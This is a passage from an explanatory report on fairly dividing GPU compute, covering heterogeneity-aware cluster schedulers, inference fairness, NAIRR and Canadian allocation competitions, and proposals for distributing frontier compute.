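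In the paper's example, three users share 60 K80s and 12 V100s. Their jobs run 1.25, 5 and 6.25 times as fast on a V100 as on a K80. An equal split gives each user 20 K80s and four V100s, equivalent to 25, 40 and 45 K80s for their respective jobs. The third user then trades the first user 20 K80s for four V100s, which raises the first user's total to the equivalent of 40 K80s and the third's to 50. The second user stays at 40. In a test with four users on 100 GPUs, trading sped up two users' work by about 30%.

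When only two users remain, there is no third user whose speedup could set the price, so Gandiva-fair splits the gain from trading equally between them. For the two researchers above, the price would be 2.75 old GPUs for a new one, and the first researcher would end up with the equivalent of 27.3 old GPUs. If the first researcher could make the speedup appear to be 2 instead of 4, the price would drop to 1.75 and the total would rise to 31.4.

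*Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Mo, Xu and Lau, 2024) found that users can also gain by lying when there are three users. In its example, new GPUs speed up the users' jobs by factors of 2, 3 and 4. The first user gains about 3% by claiming 2.8 instead of 2, because this raises the price in a second round of trading.

Gavel, a scheduler from Stanford University and Microsoft Research, has no trading. Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity-Aware Cluster Scheduling Policies for Deep Learning Workloads*, turn the choice of a fair allocation into an optimisation problem. An allocation X lists the fraction of time that each job m spends on each type of GPU. For equally weighted jobs that each use one GPU, Gavel chooses X to maximise

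min_m throughput(m, X) / throughput(m, X_equal),

where X_equal gives every job the same amount of time on each GPU. In other words, it makes the smallest improvement over an equal split as large as possible. Applied to the two researchers, this objective gives them the equivalent of 28.6 and 14.3 old GPUs, a gain of 14% each.

On a cluster of 48 GPUs from three generations, the average time to complete a job was 3.6 hours with Gavel, compared with 5.0 hours under a fair-sharing rule that ignored the differences between GPUs. In simulations with 108 GPUs, Gavel cut the average time by a factor of up to 3.5.

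Gavel satisfies the sharing incentive because an equal split is always among the allocations it considers. But Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may not be strategyproof. They cite a proof that no fair-sharing rule can combine Pareto efficiency, the sharing incentive and strategyproofness when resources are interchangeable. No rule can therefore repeat DRF's central achievement, combining these three properties, on a cluster with several generations of GPUs.

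Mo and colleagues respond with two versions of their rule, OEF. One is strategyproof and suits competing users. The other offers the sharing incentive and envy-freeness and suits users who can trust each other's reports. In their experiments, OEF raised total training throughput by up to 32% compared with earlier schedulers.

### GPUs that must work together

A cluster may have enough resources in total but not on the right servers, as with the two servers that could not fit all of user A's tasks. Running DRF separately on each server would guarantee that the tasks fit, but it can waste a lot of capacity.

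Wang, Liang and Li show in *Multi-Resource Fair Allocation in Heterogeneous Cloud Computing Systems* that applying DRF to each server separately can be inefficient. In their example, one server has 2 CPUs and 12 GB of memory, and another has 12 CPUs and 2 GB. One user's tasks each need 0.2 CPUs and 1 GB, and the other's each need 1 CPU and 0.2 GB. CPUs are scarce for both users on the first server, so DRF gives them one each, enough for five of the first user's tasks and one of the second's. Memory is scarce on the second server, so each user gets 1 GB, enough for one of the first user's tasks and five of the second's. Each user runs six tasks in total, but could run ten if the first user took the first server and the second user took the other. Treating the two servers as one pool doesn't work either, because DRF would then allocate each user about 11.7 tasks, more than the separate servers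 can fit.

Their rule, DRFH, equalises dominant shares across the whole cluster but counts only resources that a user can turn into tasks on a particular server. In this example, it gives each user ten tasks. DRFH is envy-free and Pareto efficient, and no group of users can lie in a way that benefits all of them. It offers only a weak form of the sharing incentive, because there are many ways to divide unequal servers equally and it is unclear which division should be the benchmark.

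DRFH assumes that each task runs on one server and does not depend on the others. A large training job may spread across several servers, and all of its GPUs must run at the same time and exchange updates after every step, so some jobs run much more slowly when their GPUs are far apart. *Themis* (Mahajan, Singhvi and colleagues, 2019) considers two such jobs on two machines with four GPUs each. DRF allots four GPUs to each job, but it does not specify whether they should be on one machine or split evenly across both. If they are split, each job runs more slowly than it would with one machine to itself, which is half of the cluster, so the sharing incentive fails.

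They also describe a cluster with one four-GPU machine and two two-GPU machines. DRF might put a job that is insensitive to placement on the large machine and split a sensitive one across the small machines. The owner of the sensitive job would envy the other user, and swapping the jobs would help the sensitive one without hurting the other.

Starting all of a job's GPUs together also puts large jobs at a disadvantage, because small ones fit more easily into the gaps. This is a version of the problem with indivisible tasks. Chaudhary and colleagues give an example with three users who share a four-GPU server and have two jobs each. The first user's jobs need one GPU each, the second's need two and the third's need four. For the users to get equal GPU time, each four-GPU job should run 16.7% of the time. If the scheduler picks jobs by lottery and skips those that do not fit, the four-GPU jobs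 run only about 12% of the time. Gandiva-fair also skips jobs that do not fit, but they keep their place in line and go first in the next interval, a minute or two later.

Having jobs take turns can leave GPUs idle. If a one-GPU job and a four-GPU job alternate on the same server, three GPUs are idle every other turn. Gandiva-fair fills such gaps by moving small jobs between servers. This should often be possible, since about 87% of more than 110,000 jobs recorded on a Microsoft cluster used a single GPU.

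### When a long job finishes

DRF compares the resources users hold at the moment, but somebody training a model mainly cares when the training will finish. The difference matters little when tasks are short, because the scheduler can correct an imbalance whenever a task finishes. Mahajan and colleagues studied 85 training projects on a large company's GPU cluster and found that the median task took 3.75 GPU-hours and the median project took 11.5 GPU-days. If the scheduler lets such tasks run to completion, a new user can wait hours for a GPU.

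Their scheduler, Themis, measures fairness by finish times instead:

ρ = T_shared / T_alone.

T_shared is the time a project takes on the shared cluster, including any waiting, and T_alone is the time it would take on its own 1/N of the cluster, where N is the number of projects. The sharing incentive means that ρ, the ratio T_shared/T_alone, is at most 1. For example, if four projects share 16 GPUs and one project needs 10,000 GPU-seconds of work, it would take 2,500 seconds alone on four GPUs. If it gets only two GPUs on the shared cluster, it takes 5,000 seconds and ρ is 2.

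Themis lends GPUs for a limited time, ten minutes in the main tests, and auctions them again when the loan expires. Only the projects with the highest ρ, about a fifth of them in those tests, may bid. A bid lists the ρ that a project expects with each possible set of GPUs, so a project can show that it prefers GPUs on the same machine. Themis finds the allocation that maximises the product of the bidders' values of 1/ρ, much as CEEI maximises the product of utilities.

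To discourage lying, it then withholds part of what each bidder won, taking more from projects whose presence reduces the others' results more. The withheld GPUs go at random to projects that were not in the auction. In a simulation with eight identical projects, one project gained nothing by misreporting its sensitivity to placement by up to 34%, and it lost many of its GPUs when it misreported by more.

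Mahajan and colleagues tested Themis on 64 GPUs against four other schedulers, though not against DRF itself. The highest ρ of any project was 1.75 to 3.25 times lower under Themis than under the others. Tiresias, the scheduler with the most similar aim, equalises the total GPU time that jobs have received. One short job had a ρ of 1.9 under Tiresias and 1.2 under Themis, while one long job's ρ rose from 0.9 to about 1. The short job still did worse under Themis than it would have alone, so Themis does not guarantee the sharing incentive. Themis also counts projects instead of people, which might reward a user for registering one project as two.

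All of these schedulers rely on moving jobs, and later work has examined the overhead this adds. To move a job, the scheduler must save the job's state, copy it and restart the job elsewhere. In *Fast and Fair Training for Deep Learning in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Mo, Xu and Lau (2025) measured up to 107 GB of saved state for a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, a small model by current standards.

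They also show that equal treatment can slow jobs down even if moving them between GPUs takes no time. For example, two identical jobs each need 16 passes through their data, and the cluster has one GPU that completes eight passes per minute and another that completes one. If the jobs take equal turns on both GPUs, each finishes after about 3.6 minutes. If one job stays on the fast GPU until it finishes, and the other starts on the slow GPU and then moves to the fast one, they finish after 2 and 3.75 minutes. The average finishing time is about 20% lower, and the second job finishes only slightly later than it would with equal turns.

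Their system, FFT, searches for schedules of this kind and accounts for the overhead of each move. It also compares each job's progress with the progress it would have made under an equal-share rule, and compensates jobs that fall too far behind. In their tests, FFT completed jobs up to 5.2 times faster on average than earlier schedulers and improved finish-time fairness by a factor of up to 2.2.

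Schedulers in everyday use now take the simpler step of tracking past use, which DRF ignores. NVIDIA explains that the time-based option in KAI Scheduler gives less of the surplus to teams that have recently used a lot of GPU time and more to teams that have been waiting. Guaranteed quotas stay the same. Kueue's *Admission Fair Sharing*, on by default although still in beta, likewise favors queues that have used less. Red Hat includes the feature in version 1.4 of its edition of Kueue, where operators can set how quickly past use stops counting. Tracking past use helps a team that needs many GPUs once a month, but unlike finish-time fairness, it does not consider how much work a job has left.

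### Sharing a model that is already trained

Researchers also share GPUs when they send requests to the same language model. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter applies fair sharing to the number of tokens each user receives. *Equinox* (2025) argues that equal token counts can hide very different resource use, a flaw similar to that of slots. For example, one user may send many short requests while another sends a few long ones.

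Equinox schedules requests by combining two counters, one for how well the system serves each user and one for how it uses resources. It relies on predictions instead of DRF's fixed demand vectors, because nobody knows exactly how long a reply will be until the model has written it.

*Token Latency Fairness* (2026) limits delay instead of dividing up tokens or hardware. Its criterion, δ-fairness, requires each token to arrive no more than a time δ later than it would have if the user's requests had run alone. If a token would have taken 50 milliseconds alone and δ is 20 milliseconds, it must arrive within 70. This resembles the sharing incentive, except that it applies to every token and allows a small loss. The paper's system, FairInference, controls the order in which requests run and the use of the cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for reuse. In tests, it limited sudden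 delays while keeping throughput comparably high.

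## How is scarce compute shared out by public programmes, and how might frontier compute be?

DRF divides a cluster among people who already have a right to use it. A public programme that gives researchers free computing time must first decide who gets that right and how much time each of them gets.

### What NAIRR offers

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds research, launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Federal agencies and companies contribute computing time, data and software, and researchers apply to use them. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) lists 14 other agencies and 28 private partners. The pilot's first call gave priority to safe and trustworthy AI, and projects were expected to take six months. The programme now also favours work that uses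 AI for scientific discovery, and projects can last a year.

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes what researchers can request. Federally supported systems have about 1,360 NVIDIA H100-generation GPUs and many older ones, though some of these systems also serve other programmes. Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park offer cloud computing, while the offers from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA's cloud were paused in January 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI provide access to their models, so an award can consist of tokens or credits instead of GPU time.

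*The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the systems behind the early pilot were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. NAIRR projects could use only part of that capacity, about 3.3 million GPU or server hours, which is what roughly 380 GPUs or servers provide in a year.

The programme gained a permanent organiser on 1 September 2026. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations centre will build a single portal, coordinate the providers and support users. NSF's call for proposals ruled out spending the money on hardware for researchers' projects, so the centre can make existing GPUs easier to obtain but will not add any. In August 2026, NSF announced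 a separate $100 million programme of state and regional hubs intended to expand access to computing.

### How NAIRR reviews requests

Applicants must work at an eligible organisation in the United States. Eligible organisations listed in NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* include universities, non-profits, government bodies, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Most resources do not require US citizenship. Projects must involve AI and make their results public. Teams need other funding because NAIRR does not pay for the research itself.

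At least two reviewers read each research proposal, which can be up to three pages. They consider whether it fits the programme's aims, whether the team is ready and experienced, whether the method is feasible, and whether the project needs what NAIRR offers. They also check the estimate of computing time. A committee with members from every provider then matches the selected proposals to systems, and may change the amount or the system. The programme has set no upper limit on requests. If a good project needs more than its chosen system can spare, the committee looks for capacity on other systems.

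Many proposals fail because their arithmetic doesn't support the request. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, give the example of a request for 18,000 hours on servers with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicants cite earlier experiments that took around 1,000 or 2,000 GPU-hours, but do not explain how many such experiments they plan. A better proposal lists 200 training runs, divides them among four tasks and cites a measured time of 500 GPU-hours per run. Michael and Middelkoop compare reviewing a proposal to grading a maths problem. One of their own model answers contains a slip, giving the cost of a year of language-model use as about $16,000 when its quantities and prices come to $16,500.

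Reviewers also look for experience at a similar scale, which favours teams that already have access to large computers. NAIRR offers a way around this with start-up awards, which give up to three months on one system and are decided within two weeks. Teachers can apply separately for classroom resources, and some companies offer closer collaborations under their own rules.

In April 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects. The difference may include requests still under review as well as refusals. By September 2026, NSF put the total at over 800 research projects, and Bruch counted about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. Neither gives the number of requests or the amount of computing time requested, so these figures show the programme's reach but not how scarce its GPUs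 are.

### How Canada scales requests down

Canada publishes much more about the gap between supply and demand. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada runs an annual competition for time on national computers. It measures GPU time in reference units, which give faster GPUs a higher value, so a year on one H100 counts as 12.2 unit-years. The 2025 competition drew 702 applications and had the following results for processors and GPUs.

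| Resource | Capacity | Requested | Awarded | Share of requests met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs (core-years) | 700,192 | 491,353 | 416,260 | 84% |
| GPUs (unit-years) | 19,475 | 43,862 | 13,673 | 31% |

The GPU figure was an improvement on earlier years. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *2024 Resource Allocations Competition Results* reports 21% for 2024 and between 15% and 24% for most years since 2016. New machines roughly tripled GPU capacity in 2025, but requests nearly doubled. Australia also has a shortage. The Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre's *Record Demand Highlights Australia's Growing Need for Supercomputing Power* reports that applicants to the country's 2026 scheme requested nearly three times the hours available.

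Canada's competition is only for large projects. Under the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide* for 2026, a GPU request must be for at least 25 unit-years on each cluster, or about two H100s for a year. The minimum limits the number of applications that need peer review. Researchers with smaller needs can use whatever capacity is free, without a guaranteed amount. Partly for this reason, the competition left 30% of the GPU capacity and 41% of the CPU capacity unallocated in 2025.

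Reviewers score each application out of 5. For 2026, the research methods and the case for the requested amount count for 70%, and the team's ability to manage the project counts for 30%. The 2025 score also covered scientific excellence, but reviewers are now asked to judge what the research will do, not why it matters. Applications that score 2.0 or lower receive nothing, and the Alliance scales down the other requests according to their scores and the available supply. The scaling also depends on the size of the request for CPUs, and on past use, the research area and the size of the group for GPUs.

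The Canadian rules never mention DRF, but one formula in them resembles it. To compare jobs that need different amounts of memory, the Alliance counts

core-equivalents = max(cores, memory / 4 GB).

A job with 100 cores and 16 GB of memory per core therefore counts as 400 cores. On a cluster with exactly 4 GB per core, dividing 400 by the total number of cores gives the job's dominant share. But the guide uses the formula to check whether a request reaches the minimum size, not to equalise awards.

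### The reward for asking too much

Cutting every request by the same percentage rewards applicants who ask for more than they need. Suppose four applicants request 60, 40, 40 and 20 units, and only 100 are available. The requests total 160, so each applicant receives 62.5% of their request, which gives the first applicant 37.5 units. If the first applicant asks for 120 instead, the total rises to 220 and everyone receives about 45% of their request, but the first applicant now gets about 55 units.

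| Honest request | Proportional cut | Proportional cut if the first asks for 120 | Max-min fairness, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 37.5 | 54.5 | 26.7 |
| 40 | 25 | 18.2 | 26.7 |
| 40 | 25 | 18.2 | 26.7 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 9.1 | 20 |

The first applicant gains 17 units by exaggerating, at the expense of the other three. If all four double their requests, each gets the same allocation as if nobody had exaggerated, but the requests no longer show what anyone needs. Max-min fairness removes the incentive to exaggerate because a request affects an applicant's allocation only when it is below the common limit.

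The Digital Research Alliance of Canada reports that applicants mostly request more GPU time than they need and leave some of it unused. It attributes this to the difficulty of estimating needs, but deliberate exaggeration would look much the same. The example simplifies the incentive, because the Alliance's scaling function is more complicated than a uniform cut. Reviewers who check the calculations and past use make exaggeration harder. Under the Alliance's *RAC Fast Track Application Guide*, researchers who renew an award without a new peer review cannot increase their CPU or GPU requests.

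Max-min fairness has its own weakness when projects are worthless unless they get their full request. If all four applicants are honest, a proportional cut leaves none of them with a usable award, while max-min fairness completes only the 20-unit project and wastes the other 80 units. The programme could instead use all 100 units by giving the 20-unit project and both 40-unit projects their full requests, or by doing the same for the 60-unit project and one 40-unit project. To choose between these options, the programme has to judge which projects matter more, and it can't do that from the requests alone.

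### Whose equal share?

The sharing incentive makes most sense for people who have pooled their machines. Applicants to NAIRR or Canada's competition have contributed no machines, so an equal split needs another defence. One defence is that the public pays for much of the equipment and every researcher has an equal claim to it. Another is that reviewers cannot predict which projects will succeed, so they should not try to rank them.

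Even then, someone must decide who is entitled to a share. Dividing Canada's 2025 GPU capacity equally among the 702 applications would give each about 28 unit-years, or 2.3 H100s for a year, which barely exceeds the minimum request. Dividing it among the 5,843 faculty members Canada's platform serves would give each about a quarter of an H100 for a year, far below that minimum. Many applicants would not want GPUs, which would leave more for the others, but the choice between applicants and all faculty would still matter.

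Under merit review, applicants do not have equal claims to compute. An applicant with a low score may receive nothing, which is worse than an equal split, and may envy a successful applicant. The programme would justify the difference by saying that the other project deserved more. Weighted DRF could reflect this by giving better projects larger weights, but somebody would still have to choose the weights.

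Need is a third ground, and it can conflict with merit. A team at a university with its own GPU cluster may write the stronger proposal, while a team without a cluster would gain more from an award. NAIRR considers both whether a project needs its resources and whether the team has experience.

Pareto efficiency is a reasonable aim whatever basis a programme chooses for allocating compute, because idle GPUs help nobody. Canada lets other researchers use spare capacity. NAIRR's awards are harder to rearrange because they come from many providers, in units as different as GPU-hours and model tokens. Its review process has no step in which two projects could swap awards, even if both would benefit.

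### Proposals for frontier compute

Frontier compute belongs mostly to companies, which use it themselves or sell access to it. Anyone who wants to share it differently must explain why others have a claim to it. Four prominent proposals since 2024 give different reasons, and none uses DRF.

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, appeal mainly to public benefit. They discuss how governments could steer compute towards beneficial projects, such as research on AI safety, and spread it more widely within and between countries. Governments could also use compute to change the overall pace of AI progress, or pool it in a joint international project. Sastry and colleagues present these as options to explore and give no formula for dividing chips among projects.

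They also acknowledge that badly designed controls could harm privacy, slow economic growth and concentrate power. A government that decides which projects are beneficial would have much influence over AI. Another objection is that compute is a poor guide to what a project can do. Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker is criticising rules that apply above a certain amount of compute, but the argument also weakens the case for steering AI by allocating chips.

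Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a much simpler division on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024. Under "universal basic compute", everyone would receive a slice of a future AI model's compute, which they could use, sell or donate to research. The justification is equality, and each person has their own claim to a share. Altman offered no plan for who would pay for the compute.

With resale, the idea comes close to CEEI, the market-based rival to DRF. It also avoids the problem of shares too small to be useful, since thousands of people could pool theirs to support one large project. But if most people sell their shares to the same few companies, those companies still control the compute. The scheme then works as a basic income whose value depends on the price of compute. That might be acceptable if the goal is to spread wealth, but not if it is to spread control over AI.

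The US government based its country quotas on security. In January 2025, the Commerce Department published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which placed few limits on 18 close allies and blocked exports of advanced chips to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. For most other countries, it capped each country's imports through 2027 at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, with separate rules for small orders and approved data-centre operators. The quotas only set maximums and did not entitle any country to receive chips.

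The same basic cap applied to India, with 1.4 billion people, and Switzerland, with about 9 million, so treating countries equally meant treating people very unequally. Since the rule combined the performance of all the chips into a single number, DRF would have been the same as max-min fairness here. NVIDIA objected that the rule would hold back innovation and weaken US competitiveness. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department under a new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department argued that the rule burdened companies and damaged relations with countries placed in a second tier.

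The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 Senate proposal, would have given US customers priority instead of setting quotas. Chipmakers would have had to offer them advanced AI chips before exporting the chips to China and other countries of concern. Priority would have depended on the buyer's nationality, for reasons of national security and American competitiveness. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final act that December.

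A priority rule of this kind could encourage US buyers to order extra chips to keep them from foreign competitors, although having to pay for the chips would limit this. NVIDIA mainly objected that the bill addressed a nonexistent problem, because its sales abroad did not deprive American customers. Supporters believed that US companies were already waiting for chips. The disagreement depends partly on whether manufacturers can increase production to meet foreign orders, because if they cannot, each chip sold abroad leaves one fewer for US buyers.
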